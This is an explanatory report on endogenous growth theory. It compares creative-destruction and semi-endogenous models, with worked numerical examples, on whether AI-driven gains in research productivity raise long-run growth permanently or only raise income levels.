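# Does automated research raise the long-run growth rate for good? Fully endogenous creative-destruction models and their semi-endogenous rivals

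## Research, ideas and the long-run growth rate

Growth theory is the study of why income per person rises over the decades and what determines how fast. In Robert Solow's 1956 model, lasting growth comes from technical progress, which the model takes as given. Since about 1990 economists have built models in which that progress comes from research that firms pay for because they expect to profit from it. Many of these models involve creative destruction, in which a firm develops a better version of a product, takes the market from the firm that made the previous version, and earns profits until another firm displaces it in the same way.

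Economists who build these models disagree about what happens when research becomes permanently more productive. Technology in the developed world has improved by about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution, according to *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023). Suppose AI causes a single, permanent doubling in what a unit of research yields, and nothing else changes. What would the growth rate be fifty years later?

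In a fully endogenous model, long-run growth depends on research incentives and research productivity, even with a constant population. In the simplest case, growth jumps from 2% to 4% and is still 4% a century later. In a semi-endogenous model, ideas get harder to find, and long-run growth depends on how fast research input grows. Growth also jumps to 4% on the first day, but then drifts back toward 2%. People stay richer than they would have been, but their incomes eventually grow no faster than before.

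The doubling is hypothetical, though AI already does a good deal of research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. Anthropic said its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Both figures cover research inside AI companies, and neither measures how much more a unit of research yields.

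### Growth effects and level effects

Economists distinguish growth effects, which change the long-run growth rate, from level effects, which raise income by a fixed proportion but leave the long-run growth rate unchanged.

An income of 100 grows to 269 after fifty years at 2% a year, and to 438 at 3%. If the 2% economy also gets a one-off gain of 25% at the start, it reaches 336. It has the higher income for the first 22 years, but the 3% economy then overtakes it and the gap keeps widening. After 100 years, the 3% economy has an income of 1,922, compared with 906 for the 2% economy with the one-off gain.

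A level effect can still be large, and it need not arrive all at once. If the 25% gain is spread evenly over twenty years, income grows by about 3.1% a year during that period. Someone looking at the statistics in year fifteen would see growth of about 3% and could not tell whether it was permanent.

This difficulty also arises in real economies. Jones (2002) pointed out that the share of American workers doing research and development tripled between 1950 and 1993, to more than 0.75%. In a Solow-type model, such a rise speeds up growth for a while and leaves income permanently higher, whereas in many endogenous growth models it should speed up growth permanently. The two accounts can look alike for decades, and in *Resetting the Innovation Clock*, Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026) say such slow transitions are why economists have been arguing since the mid-1990s without agreeing.

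### Why ideas differ from other inputs

Both kinds of model start from the fact that ideas are nonrivalrous, so any number of people can use the same idea at once. Most other inputs to production are rivalrous. While one person is driving a truck, for example, nobody else can drive it. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, gives the design of a computer chip as an example of an idea. Once engineers have the design, one factory or ten can use it without anyone having to invent it again. He also quotes an 1813 letter in which Thomas Jefferson compared an idea to a flame: "he who lights his taper at mine, receives light without darkening me."

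Production therefore has increasing returns to scale. With the same stock of ideas, a firm can double its output of chips by building a second factory like the first and hiring the same number of people to run it. If the stock of ideas doubles as well, output more than doubles.

Income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per head. A thousand extra trucks in a country of a million people come to a thousandth of a truck each, whereas a better truck design can improve every truck. A larger population can therefore make the average person richer if it contains more researchers. Edmund Phelps, one of the first to derive this, wrote in 1968 that he would not go back and halve past populations "for fear of losing Mozart in the process". Jones (1998), in *Growth: With or Without Scale Effects?*, argues that the size of the economy must therefore affect either the growth rate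 or the level of income in any model built on ideas. The families of models disagree mainly about which of the two it affects.

Nonrivalry also explains why these models need profits. Under perfect competition, paying workers and the owners of machines what they contribute at the margin uses up all output, leaving nothing for whoever had the idea. Innovators therefore need some market power to recover their costs. In creative-destruction models, they have it until the next innovator arrives.

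### The common idea equation

Most of the rival models are special cases of one equation. In the form that Herzer (2020), in *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models*, uses, it reads:

growth rate of A = δ · A^(φ−1) · (X/Q^β)^λ

A is the level of technology, and its growth drives income per person in the long run. X is research input, which economists usually measure by the number of researchers or total research spending.

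δ is research productivity: how much innovation one unit of research input yields, other things equal. This is the number that AI doubles in the opening question.

The exponent λ lies between 0 and 1 and allows for people getting in each other's way. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. At λ = ½ they produce only 1.41 times as much, because some of them duplicate what others are doing. This makes a doubling of δ different from a doubling of X. At λ = ½, an economy would need four times the research input to match what a doubled δ does for it. So a claim that AI "doubles research" is ambiguous until somebody says which of the two it doubles. (At λ = 0, research input drops out altogether and technology grows on its own, which is Solow's case.)

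Q is the product range, the number of product lines over which research is spread, and β sets how much the spreading matters. If β = 0, the spreading has no effect, as if each discovery improved every product at once. If β = 1, growth depends on research per product line, so a country with twice the researchers and twice the products gets no extra growth from its size.

The remaining term, φ, measures how much past ideas help present research. Suppose φ = ½ and technology has quadrupled. Each researcher now produces twice as much new technology a year as before, but the stock is four times as large, so with the same number of researchers, technology grows half as fast. A constant research force can hold the growth rate steady only if φ = 1, meaning that each researcher's output rises in proportion to the stock of past ideas. If φ is below zero, past discoveries make researchers less productive.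 Jones compares this case to fishing in a pond with 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder.

Three settings of φ and β give the three families of models. The table assumes, as the models with β = 1 do, that the product range grows at the same rate as the population, n.

| Family | φ | β | Long-run growth rate of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First models, around 1990 | 1 | 0 | δ · X^λ |
| Fully endogenous without a scale effect | 1 | 1 | δ · (X/Q)^λ |
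| Semi-endogenous | below 1 | 0 | λn/(1−φ) |

Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, sort the literature in much the same way. They and many later writers call the second family "Schumpeterian", after Joseph Schumpeter, who made creative destruction famous. The label is a little unfortunate, since some of the first models already included creative destruction.

### Jones's objection and the two replies

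Paul Romer, Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman, and Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt built the first models. In all of them a lasting rise in δ raises the growth rate for good, but so does a rise in the number of researchers. Because of this scale effect, if the population doubles and the same fraction of it does research, the growth rate doubles at λ = 1. If the population keeps growing exponentially, so does the growth rate. The models avoid this by holding population constant, which is fine for working out the mechanism but fits twentieth-century countries poorly.

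Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, found no evidence that productivity growth rises with the number of researchers. The number of scientists and engineers doing research and development in the United States rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s. In Japan it rose from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987. Meanwhile, productivity growth showed no distinct trend in the United States or Germany and trended downward in France and Japan. Countries borrowing each other's ideas can't explain this, because researcher numbers were rising in all four. Jones also found that American incomes grew 1.81% a year from 1880 to 1929 and 1.91% from 1950 to 1987, but the margin of error on the change runs from −1.69 to +1.88 percentage points, so this comparison can't rule out a doubling of the growth rate. The researcher counts are much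 stronger evidence, because at λ = 1 five times the researchers should have meant five times the productivity growth, and even at λ = ½ growth should have more than doubled.

Both later families are replies to this objection, and each of them changes one number in the equation.

Jones himself responded in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) by lowering φ, and Samuel Kortum and Paul Segerstrom soon built models of the same type. With φ below 1, the term A^(φ−1) shrinks as technology advances, so a constant research force produces ever slower growth. Growth can hold steady only if X^λ rises as fast as A^(1−φ), so the steady growth rate of technology equals λ/(1−φ) times the growth rate of research input. In these models the American record is no longer puzzling, because the country needed more and more researchers just to keep its growth rate constant.

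In the long run, the number of human researchers cannot grow faster than the population, so the population growth rate n replaces the growth rate of X. If λ = 1, φ = ½ and the population grows by 1% a year, technology grows by 2% a year. δ no longer appears, so doubling it raises the level of income but not its long-run growth rate. Research subsidies also have only level effects, and if the population stops growing, exponential growth in income per person cannot last. This conclusion, which many economists found gloomy, depends on the assumption that only people do research.

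The other reply leaves φ at 1 and raises β to 1. It goes back to Young's *Growth Without Scale Effects* (1998), and Pietro Peretto, Howitt, and Elias Dinopoulos and Peter Thompson each developed versions of it. A bigger economy supports more products, so its extra researchers work on extra product lines and the number per line stays the same. If researchers and products both increased fivefold, growth would not accelerate. Because past ideas still help in exact proportion, the growth rate still depends on δ and on the share of the economy's resources that goes into research.

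The weakness of this approach is that it needs two conditions to hold exactly, where the first models needed one. Jones showed that if the product range grows more slowly than the population, the scale effect returns, and if it grows faster, research per product falls until population growth is the only remaining source of income growth. Later tests comparing the two kinds of model have reached different conclusions. Ha and Howitt favored the fully endogenous models, while Herzer favored the semi-endogenous ones.

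If the fully endogenous reply is right, long-run growth depends on how much firms are willing to spend on research for each product line, which in turn depends on how much a firm would gain by displacing the current leader.

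## How creative-destruction models turn research productivity into growth

In a 1992 model, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt worked out the value of displacing a market leader, and they shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for it. Aghion, Jones and Jones restate the model in a short appendix to *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, and *What Do We Learn From Schumpeterian Growth Theory?* (Aghion, Akcigit and Howitt, 2013) fills in most of the algebra that the appendix skips.

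The economy has L people, and L never changes. Each of them either makes goods or does research. Write M for the number who make goods and X for the number of researchers, so L = M + X. The goods workers make a single component, one unit each, and other firms turn the component into final output:

Y = A · M^a

A is the quality of the best component so far. The exponent a lies between 0 and 1, so extra components add less and less. (It is not the α that stands for capital's exponent, since this economy has no capital.)

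Each researcher finds a better component at an average rate of δ per year, so X researchers produce innovations at the rate δX. The timing is random, so a rate of 0.11 means one innovation about every nine years on average, with some gaps much longer. Each innovation multiplies A by z, so z = 1.2 makes the new component 20% better than the old one. The inventor gets a patent that never expires, but it covers only that version and becomes worthless as soon as somebody else finds a better one.

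### What an innovation is worth

The firm with the best component is a monopolist, and it sells less if it raises its price. Its most profitable price is w/a, where w is the wage, and its yearly profit at that price is k·w·M, where k = (1−a)/a. With a = 0.8, the price is 25% above the cost of making the component, and profit is a quarter of the wage bill.

The leader can charge this much only if its component is so much better that buyers wouldn't go back to the old one sold at cost. With a = 0.8, the step must be at least 1.195, so 1.2 is just large enough.

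How much would someone pay for that stream of profit? If the leader were safe forever and the interest rate r were 5%, a profit of $1 million a year would be worth $20 million. But the leader also loses everything at the rate δX. An investor therefore wants a return that covers both the interest and the risk of displacement, and the value of an innovation is

V = profit / (r + δX)

With δX at 11% a year, the same $1 million a year is worth only about $6.3 million.

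The leader does no research in the basic model because success would bring it only the difference between the new profits and the ones it already has, whereas an outsider would gain all of V. Kenneth Arrow described this effect in 1962.

### How many people do research

A worker choosing a job compares the wage from making goods with the expected reward from research, which is δ times the value of the next innovation. If research pays better, people move into it until the two are equal. The rest of the model depends on this arbitrage condition.

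The next innovator will earn profits in an economy whose technology is z times better, where wages and profits are both z times higher. So the condition is

w = δ · z·k·w·M / (r + δX)

The wage appears on both sides and cancels, leaving

r + δX = δzk·M

The right side is the yearly profit that a dollar of research wages can be expected to bring in. The left side is the return an investor needs. As people move from goods into research, the left side goes up because leaders lose their place sooner, and the right side goes down because each leader sells less. The two meet at one number of researchers:

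X = (δzkL − r) / (δ(1 + zk))

Average growth is the number of innovations per year times the size of each, measured in logarithms: g = δX · ln z. Substituting for X (a step made here, since the survey leaves the two formulas separate) gives

g = ln z · (δzkL − r) / (1 + zk)

If δzkL is below r, research is unprofitable, so nobody does any and the economy doesn't grow. Above that point, anything that makes research more profitable, such as a lower interest rate, a larger step or a subsidy, permanently raises the growth rate. With the numbers in the next example, a subsidy covering half of every researcher's wage would raise growth from 2.0% to 3.8%, assuming the government could fund it without distorting anything else.

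### Doubling research productivity

If a = 0.8, z = 1.2, r = 5%, δ = 0.642 and L = 1, so that M and X are shares of the workforce, the formula gives growth of 2.0% a year. About 17% of the workforce does research in this example, far more than in any real country, so it illustrates how the model's variables move and shouldn't be read as a forecast.

Now double δ to 1.284. Growth goes to 4.7%.

Doubling research productivity more than doubles growth. Each researcher finds twice as many innovations, which raises growth from 2.0% to 4.0% even if nobody changes jobs. Research also becomes more profitable, so the share of people doing it rises from 17.1% to 20.1%, which adds another 0.7 percentage points.

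The second change is fairly small because displacement offsets most of the extra reward. With the same number of researchers, doubling δ doubles the chance of winning, but it also doubles the chance of losing the prize afterwards. The expected reward from research therefore rises by only about 19% relative to the wage. At a zero interest rate it wouldn't rise at all, and growth would exactly double. The share of people in research can't exceed 23% in this example, however high δ goes.

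The interest rate has stayed at 5% so far because the basic model assumes that people don't mind whether they consume now or later, apart from a fixed rate of impatience. But most people who expect to be much richer in ten years want to spend some of that money now, and it takes a higher interest rate to make them wait. Under a common assumption about preferences (logarithmic utility), the interest rate equals the rate of impatience plus the growth rate. *Sustained economic growth through technological progress* (2025), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' scientific background to the prize, builds this into a version with many products, where the random steps average out into smooth growth.

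If impatience is 3%, the interest rate is still 5% when growth is 2%, but it rises with growth. A rough calculation that puts this rule into the one-product formula shows growth settling at 4.4% and the interest rate at 7.4% after δ doubles.

| | Share doing research | Average time as leader | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before (δ = 0.642) | 17.1% | 9.1 years | 2.0% |
| δ doubled, nobody changes jobs | 17.1% | 4.6 years | 4.0% |
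| δ doubled, people change jobs | 20.1% | 3.9 years | 4.7% |
| The same, with a rising interest rate | 18.7% | 4.2 years | 4.4% |

If the interest rate rose two percentage points for every point of growth, again starting from 5%, growth would reach 4.1%. The rising interest rate eliminates nearly half of the increase in researchers in the first case and most of it in the second, but it does not reduce the direct effect of the doubling.

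### Why the jump is permanent

The first innovation raises A from 1 to 1.2. After ten innovations A is 6.19, and the eleventh raises it to 7.43. The eleventh increase is about six times as large as the first, but it takes the same number of researchers the same time on average. This follows from the model's assumptions that each innovation raises A by the same proportion and that the chance of finding one doesn't depend on A.

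In the common idea equation, this corresponds to φ = 1, λ = 1 and β = 0. The equation's δ equals this model's δ multiplied by ln z, because the model's δ is measured in innovations and the equation's in growth. If researchers can produce 20% improvements twice as often, they can keep doing so indefinitely, so growth is permanently higher.

Growth also depends on firms continuing to pay researchers. Wages rise with technology, so research gets more expensive every time A goes up. If the profits from an innovation stayed the same in dollars, firms would hire fewer and fewer researchers and growth would die out. But profits rise by the same 20% as wages, so the incentive to do research stays the same as A rises. This is why w cancelled in the arbitrage condition.

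In the version given by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, firms buy research with goods instead of hiring researchers. The cost of a given chance of success rises in exact proportion to the quality of the product the firm is trying to beat. The reward rises in the same proportion, so the two cancel again. If the cost rose even slightly faster than quality, as semi-endogenous models assume, each improvement would be a little less worth attempting than the last.

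The economy also jumps to its new growth rate immediately, because the basic model has no capital to build up first. The only loss comes at the start, when some people leave goods production for research, which lowers output by about 3% in the fixed-interest example. Faster growth makes up for this in a little over a year. After fifty years, income is on average about 3.7 times what it would have been without the doubling, and the ratio keeps rising.

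### Shorter leads and smaller steps

Growth can speed up in this model only if turnover gets faster or the steps get bigger. In the fixed-interest example, the average leader's time at the top falls from about nine years to about four. The Academy's paper compares 159 American industries between 1988 and 2022 and finds that labor productivity grew faster where more firms closed down. That fits the mechanism, though a correlation across industries can't show whether a rise in δ would speed up the whole economy for good.

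Faster turnover might also change what firms try to invent. The basic model fixes the step at z, while real firms can choose between a safe small improvement and a risky large one. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) adds this choice to a creative-destruction model in which AI does some of the research tasks and people do the rest. Firms innovate by combining existing ideas. Ideas from distant fields are harder to combine but give a bigger improvement when the combination works.

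AI makes all combinations easier, especially distant ones, which should push firms toward bigger steps. But rivals have AI too, so leaders lose their place sooner and have less time to earn back the cost of a risky project. When AI does few of the tasks, the first effect is stronger and firms become more ambitious. Under some conditions, there is a threshold beyond which the second effect is stronger and more automation makes firms more cautious. Growth may still keep rising because innovations come more often, but it can also rise for a while and then fall.

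How small would the steps have to get to cancel out a doubling of δ? In the example with a fixed interest rate, they would have to shrink from 20% to about 13%. This calculation, made here, allows for the fact that a leader with a smaller advantage has to charge a lower price, which makes research less attractive. A fall of that size is possible, but it is large, and a smaller one would leave part of the gain. So firms' choice of step size is a reason to doubt the figure of 4.7%, though it doesn't bring back the fading that semi-endogenous models predict. Whatever growth rate the economy ends up with, it keeps. (In a two-stage model of their own, where one stage of research still needs people, Aghion, Jones and Jones find that faster displacement can even stop growth.)

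### Doubling the population does the same

A problem with the growth formula is that δ and L appear in it only as the product δL. Setting L = 2 with δ still at 0.642 therefore gives the same 4.7% growth as doubling research productivity.

In the model, doubling the population doubles the number of researchers even if the share in research stays the same, and that alone raises growth to 4.0%. The market also doubles in size, so a better component earns twice the profit but takes no more work to find. This draws a larger share of people into research, which adds the other 0.7 percentage points. Both effects arise because ideas are nonrivalrous.

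But this prediction fits the evidence badly. If the population grew by 1% a year, doubling about every 70 years, the model predicts that an economy growing at 2.0% today would be growing at 4.7% in 70 years and at 10.1% in 140. Jones's figures for the twentieth century show nothing like this acceleration. The same problem arises in the Academy's version, where firms spend goods on research instead of hiring people to do it, because research productivity and the size of the workforce still appear only multiplied together.

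This is awkward for anyone who wants to use the model to think about AI. In the model, doubling δ raises growth for good because of the same term that makes doubling the population do so. Choosing different values for a, z or r can't remove the population effect while keeping the effect of δ. That requires changing the structure of the model, for example so that a larger population spreads its researchers over more products.

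## Spreading research over a growing range of products

In the 1992 model, every researcher is trying to improve the same component, so a larger population improves it faster. Alwyn Young's *Growth Without Scale Effects* avoids this result by drawing on Seabury C. Gilfillan's 1935 observation that inventors tend to solve the same problem in several ways at once. For example, a 1901 book listed 20 ways to make the piston-rod guide that James Watt needed for his steam engine. Young argued that a bigger market supports more of these parallel solutions. Consumers gain from the choice, but each solution needs its own researchers to keep improving it. The number of researchers can therefore keep growing without any product improving faster.

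Pietro Peretto independently reached the same answer in 1998, in a model where firms cut production costs instead of improving their products. *Schumpeterian Growth without Scale Effects* (Dinopoulos and Thompson, 1998) and *Steady endogenous growth with population and R & D inputs growing* (Howitt, 1999) developed the idea further.

Suppose a country has 1,000 researchers spread evenly over 100 product lines, and the ten people on each line improve it by 2% a year. If a country with twice as many researchers has twice as many lines, it also has ten people on each, and its products also improve by 2% a year.

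### Growth from quality and growth from variety

The wider range does add something to income. Suppose M people make goods, spread evenly over Q product lines, each of quality A. If buyers treat the products as imperfect substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution θ, total output is worth

Y = A · M · Q^(1/(θ−1))

At θ = 4, doubling the range of products raises output by 26% with the same number of production workers, because buyers value variety. When θ is lower, products replace each other less easily, so variety is worth more.

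If a constant share of the population makes goods, income per person grows as fast as A, plus 1/(θ−1) times the growth rate of Q. The range grows with the population, at n, and A follows the common idea equation with φ = 1 and β = 1. So

g = n/(θ−1) + δ · (X/Q)^λ

Dinopoulos and Şener (2007), in *New Directions in Schumpeterian Growth Theory*, derive essentially the same formula for λ = 1. With the population growing 1% a year and θ = 4, variety adds about 0.33 percentage points a year to growth. Research policy can't change that contribution in the long run. The rest of growth comes from quality improvements, which depend on research per product line.

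In most of these models, the range of products keeps pace with the population because of free entry. Launching a product line takes a certain amount of labor. As the population grows, each line sells more, so launching another becomes profitable, and firms enter until sales per line return to their original level.

Dinopoulos and Şener use a simpler mechanism from a 1998 textbook by Aghion and Howitt. Each person has a small chance every year of accidentally starting a new product line while imitating an existing product. If one person in 10,000 does this each year and population grows 1% a year, the economy settles at one product line per 100 people.

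The range of products adjusts slowly, though. By this report's calculation, if the population suddenly doubled, the range would take about 70 years to close half the gap to its new long-run level. While the range was catching up, each product line would have extra researchers and growth would be faster. A larger population could therefore speed up growth for generations and still have only a level effect in the long run. Dinopoulos and Thompson argue that the transition in their own model can account for the scale effects in preindustrial and early industrial times.

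The accidental version also fails to sustain growth if the population stops growing. People keep adding product lines without closing any, so research per line keeps shrinking and growth falls toward zero. Quality growth can continue with a constant population only if some products are also discontinued.

### Whether firms respond with more products

If the population alone determines Q, doubling δ works much as it did in the 1992 model. Each product line is like a small copy of that economy, with L/Q, the number of people per line, replacing L in the growth formula. Quality growth still rises from 2.0% to 4.7% when δ doubles, and a subsidy covering half of researchers' wages still raises it to 3.8%. But doubling the population now doubles Q too, so L/Q is unchanged and quality growth stays at 2.0%.

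But firms decide how many products to launch, and cheaper research may lead them to launch more. If Q doubled along with δ, research per line would halve, and at λ = 1 quality growth would return to 2.0%. The effect on growth therefore depends on how the number of products responds, and the models differ on this.

Young's model is the exception in which the growing range of products absorbs all the added research. Before each period, a firm pays an up-front cost of f · e^(μs), where s is the ratio of its target quality to the best quality so far. It raises its target until another 1% of quality would increase this cost and its sales by the same percentage, which happens at s = (θ−1)/μ. With θ = 4 and μ = 2.94, for example, quality rises by 2% per period.

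Neither f nor the size of the population appears in that ratio. If AI halved f, twice as many firms would enter, each would still choose a 2% step, and the economy would get a one-time 26% gain from variety. Refunding a fixed share of research spending and opening trade between two countries also have only level effects. Growth changes only if larger steps become cheaper relative to smaller ones. A fall in μ would do this, as would a subsidy that rises with the size of the improvement.

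There is a complication in applying this to AI. Young's up-front cost includes a fixed part that a firm must pay even if it improves nothing. If AI cut only the research part, firms would choose larger steps and growth would rise for good. (This is a derivation made here, since Young considers subsidies on the whole cost.)

Howitt starts from the same proliferation of products but finds that research subsidies raise long-run growth. A growing population increases total demand, but that demand is divided among more products, so the reward for any one innovation doesn't rise. Segerstrom (1998), in *The Long-Run Growth Effects of R&D Subsidies*, helps to explain why subsidies still raise growth. In Howitt's model, doubling the money spent on improvement research doubles the results, while new-product research has diminishing returns, so extra money goes mainly into improvement. Dinopoulos and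 Thompson overturn some of Young's conclusions about policy and welfare, but Segerstrom groups their model with Young's because a general research subsidy has no long-run growth effect in either.

All these models need Q to grow in step with the population. Dinopoulos and Şener think critics make too much of this. They argue that economists routinely accept other exact conditions, such as constant returns to scale, and that the market produces this one, because firms enter whenever sales per line get large enough. They add that in semi-endogenous models, the modeler simply assumes that research gets harder as technology advances.

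The argument about β is reasonable, but free entry can explain only why a larger population has more products. It doesn't explain why ten researchers could keep improving a product by 2% a year forever, as φ = 1 requires.

### Products that run out of ideas

Research on particular products and industries suggests that it takes more and more researchers to keep up the same pace of improvement. Aghion and colleagues accept this finding and propose a model in which growth continues anyway.

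In their model, new firms do the new-product research and existing firms do the improvement research. A firm that launches a product keeps improving it until, at some random moment, it runs out of ideas. Its product's quality then stays fixed while the average keeps rising, so its sales shrink relative to other firms', and it eventually closes. Meanwhile, other firms have launched new products with plenty of room for improvement. Film cameras, for instance, developed from simple boxes into sophisticated single-lens reflex models. When little room for improvement remained, the digital camera arrived, and engineers could start improving sensors and software.

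Long-run growth in income per person is

g = n/(θ−1) + u − (n + ε)(1 − b)/(θ−1)

The first term is the gain from variety, as before. The second, u, is the yearly rate at which a firm improves a product that still has ideas left in it. The last term is a drag. It reflects the fact that products run out of ideas, at a rate of ε a year, and that new ones start below the average, with sales of only b times those of an average product. (The notation here is simpler than the paper's.)

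The improvement rate u comes from comparing the costs and benefits of improving a product. At θ = 4, a product that gets 1% better sells about 3% more, so it is worth about 3% more. The cost of improving it faster goes up with u. And free entry determines what a product is worth, because firms keep launching products until a new one is worth exactly the wages spent on creating it. In the calibrated version, these conditions give

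u = (θ−1)/b · c_new/c_imp

where c_new is the labor needed to launch a product and c_imp measures the labor needed to improve one.

Cheaper launches therefore slow product improvement. They attract more firms, so each firm sells less and has less to gain from a better product.

Aghion and colleagues calibrate the model to match American data: growth of 2% a year, an average establishment of 18.1 employees, 8.7% of establishments closing each year, and the spread of establishment sizes. They set population growth at 1% and θ at 4. Launching a product then takes about 49 worker-years, ideas for a product run out after a little over four years on average, and a new product starts with about 66% of average sales. Firms improve their live products by about 4.4% a year. With these values, the formula gives 0.33 + 4.38 − 2.71 = 2.00%.

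Quality accounts for 1.67 points of the 2% growth rate and variety for 0.33. Only about 41% of products are still improving at any time. Their improvements add 1.78 points to growth, while new products subtract 0.11 because they start out with below-average quality. If the population stopped growing, growth would fall only to 1.78%. The paper presents the exercise as an illustration, not a rigorous estimate, which seems right because it uses four targets to set four parameters.

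Two assumptions keep quality growing. One is that new products start at a fixed fraction of the current average quality. Without it, each generation of products would begin at the same old level, the gains would disappear whenever a firm closed, and only the 0.33 points from variety would remain. The assumption plays the same role here as φ = 1 in the earlier models. Aghion and colleagues cite as evidence for it that newer cohorts of American manufacturing plants are more productive than older ones. They also cite an estimate that about three quarters of American productivity growth between 2003 and 2013 came from existing firms improving their own products, which wouldn't fit a model where only new products matter. Neither finding shows that the fraction stays constant over the very long run.

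The other assumption is that a launch always takes the same amount of labor, so its cost in dollars rises with wages. If launches took more and more labor, the number of firms would grow more slowly than the population, each firm would have more and more researchers, and growth would accelerate without limit. In the United States, revenue per firm rises with productivity, which suggests that entry costs rise too, and the number of firms has roughly kept pace with the population. This evidence is consistent with the assumption so far, but AI could change the amount of labor a launch takes, and the assumption would no longer hold if that amount kept changing year after year.

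### Which kind of research AI makes cheaper

The two costs enter the formula for u only as a ratio, and Aghion and colleagues use this to work out the effects of subsidies. A 10% subsidy for improvement research raises long-run growth by almost 0.5 percentage points, although growth first dips as people leave production. A 10% subsidy for new-product research lowers long-run growth by about 0.43 percentage points. Subsidizing both kinds equally doesn't change long-run growth, and they say the model's policy predictions are then essentially those of a semi-endogenous model.

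The same equations show what happens if AI cuts the costs themselves. The following figures are derived here, from the paper's calibration:

| What gets cheaper | Improvement rate (u) | Products per person, compared with before | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.4% | 1 | 2.0% |
| Improvement research, by half | 8.8% | 0.45 | 6.4% |
| Both kinds, by half | 4.4% | 2 | 2.0% |
| New-product research, by a quarter | 3.3% | 2.2 | 0.9% |

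If it gets cheaper to improve products but not to create new ones, firms improve their products twice as fast and growth more than triples. The economy ends up with fewer and larger product lines. That loss of variety would cost consumers nearly a quarter of their income, but the extra 4.4 percentage points of growth would make up for it in roughly six years.

If both kinds of research get cheaper, the gain goes entirely into launching more products. The range doubles, which raises income by about 26%, and growth returns to 2%. Growth in this fully endogenous model responds to incentives and continues even with a constant population, yet halving the cost of all research has only a level effect.

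If launches alone get cheaper, growth falls. The table shows launch costs cut by a quarter rather than a half because the formula stops working at a cut of about 38%. At that point, firms improve their products so slowly that average quality no longer rises, and obsolete products never fall far enough behind for firms to drop them. It would be odd if cheaper innovation really slowed growth this much. The authors note that their model leaves out knowledge that spreads from new products to other firms, and with enough of that, cheaper launches could raise growth.

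The 6.4% is also uncertain because it depends on the model's ceiling on how fast a firm can improve a product, however much it spends. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) criticizes models of this kind because their economies could grow much faster just by having fewer products. Aghion and colleagues include the ceiling to prevent a related awkward result, but they require only that it be above 4.4%, the rate firms choose in the calibration. If it were 6%, halving the cost of improvement would raise growth to 3.6%, and cutting the cost further would not raise growth any more.

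Halving a cost is like doubling X, which isn't always equivalent to doubling δ, the change in the opening question. For launches the two are equivalent, because twice the people produce twice the launches. But for improvement research λ is ½ in the calibration, so doubling δ cuts the cost to a quarter. Doubling δ in both kinds of research therefore doubles the ratio of launch cost to improvement cost, and growth goes to 6.4% after all (again ignoring the ceiling).

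The effect on long-run growth therefore depends on what AI does inside a research team. If AI systems mainly act as additional researchers, both costs fall by similar proportions and the growth effect disappears. If they make whole projects more productive in a way that hiring more people couldn't, some of the effect remains. AI agents that take over coding and testing seem closer to additional researchers, but good AI tools may well make a team's projects somewhat more productive as a whole too.

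It is also unclear whether AI will help more with improving existing products or with creating new ones. An AI agent that finds and fixes faults in an existing product makes improvement cheaper, but the same agent might let five people launch a product that used to take fifty. We can't tell which effect will be larger from the share of research tasks that AI can complete, because that share could rise in both kinds of research at once.

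AI could also help firms find more ideas for products that would otherwise be exhausted. If products took twice as long to run out of ideas, growth in the calibrated model would rise to about 3.3%, even with both costs unchanged.

*Effects of R&D Subsidies in a Hybrid Model of Endogenous Growth* (Chu and Wang 2020) finds a similar split in a later model of Peretto's. In the version where firms do both kinds of research, subsidies for improvement raise long-run growth. Subsidies for new products speed up growth early on, when firms are only adding products. They lower it in the long run because, as in the model of Aghion and colleagues, more products mean a smaller market for each, so firms have less reason to improve them.

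Segerstrom shows that even subsidies for improving products can slow growth. In his model, improving products and creating new ones both get harder as technology advances, partly because US patents per researcher had fallen by 2.2% a year between 1965 and 1993. A subsidy for all research speeds up both kinds at first. But research then gets harder faster than usual, and both kinds slow down until population growth can sustain them again. In the long run, one kind can be faster than before only if the other is slower.

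Whether growth ends up higher depends on whether research shifts toward improving existing products or creating new ones. As an illustration, suppose the population grows 1% a year, intermediate products have an exponent of one third in production, and the difficulty of research rises with the square of technology. An economy doing only improvement research could then grow 1% a year, and one doing only new-product research could grow 2%. A subsidy that pulls researchers toward improvement therefore lowers growth, whereas it raises growth in the models of Aghion and colleagues and of Chu and Wang.

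In Howitt's model, research difficulty rises only in proportion to technology, so population growth does not limit improvement research, and shifting effort toward it always raises long-run growth. In Segerstrom's model, difficulty rises faster, so the economy needs a growing supply of researchers just to maintain its growth rate, and neither a subsidy nor a higher δ can push long-run growth in this example above 2%.

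## Why the same gain fades in semi-endogenous models

Segerstrom's ceiling comes from an assumption shared by all semi-endogenous models that progress makes further progress harder. Jones built this into his 1995 model by setting φ below 1. Kortum and Segerstrom each offered a possible explanation for it.

### How progress makes research harder

Kortum's 1997 model treats research as a random search for techniques, in which a new technique counts as progress only if it beats the best one so far. After a thousand tries, the next has about a one in a thousand chance of beating them all. After a million, the chance is about one in a million. A constant number of researchers therefore finds improvements less and less often. If the number of tries each year keeps growing at a constant rate, improvements arrive at a steady pace.

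In Segerstrom's *Endogenous Growth without Scale Effects* (1998), growth comes from creative destruction. Firms race to improve products, and each industry has an index of research difficulty that rises as research goes on. If the index rises 10% with every innovation and the number of researchers grows 1% a year, the pace of innovation settles at one per industry every ten years, the only pace at which difficulty also rises 1% a year. If research became twice as productive, innovations would come faster for a while, but difficulty would also rise faster, until the firm with the best product again kept its lead for ten years on average. In the 1992 model, the same doubling shortened the average lead permanently. Segerstrom's model explains what he set out to explain, which is why patenting stayed roughly constant for thirty years while research employment rose sharply.

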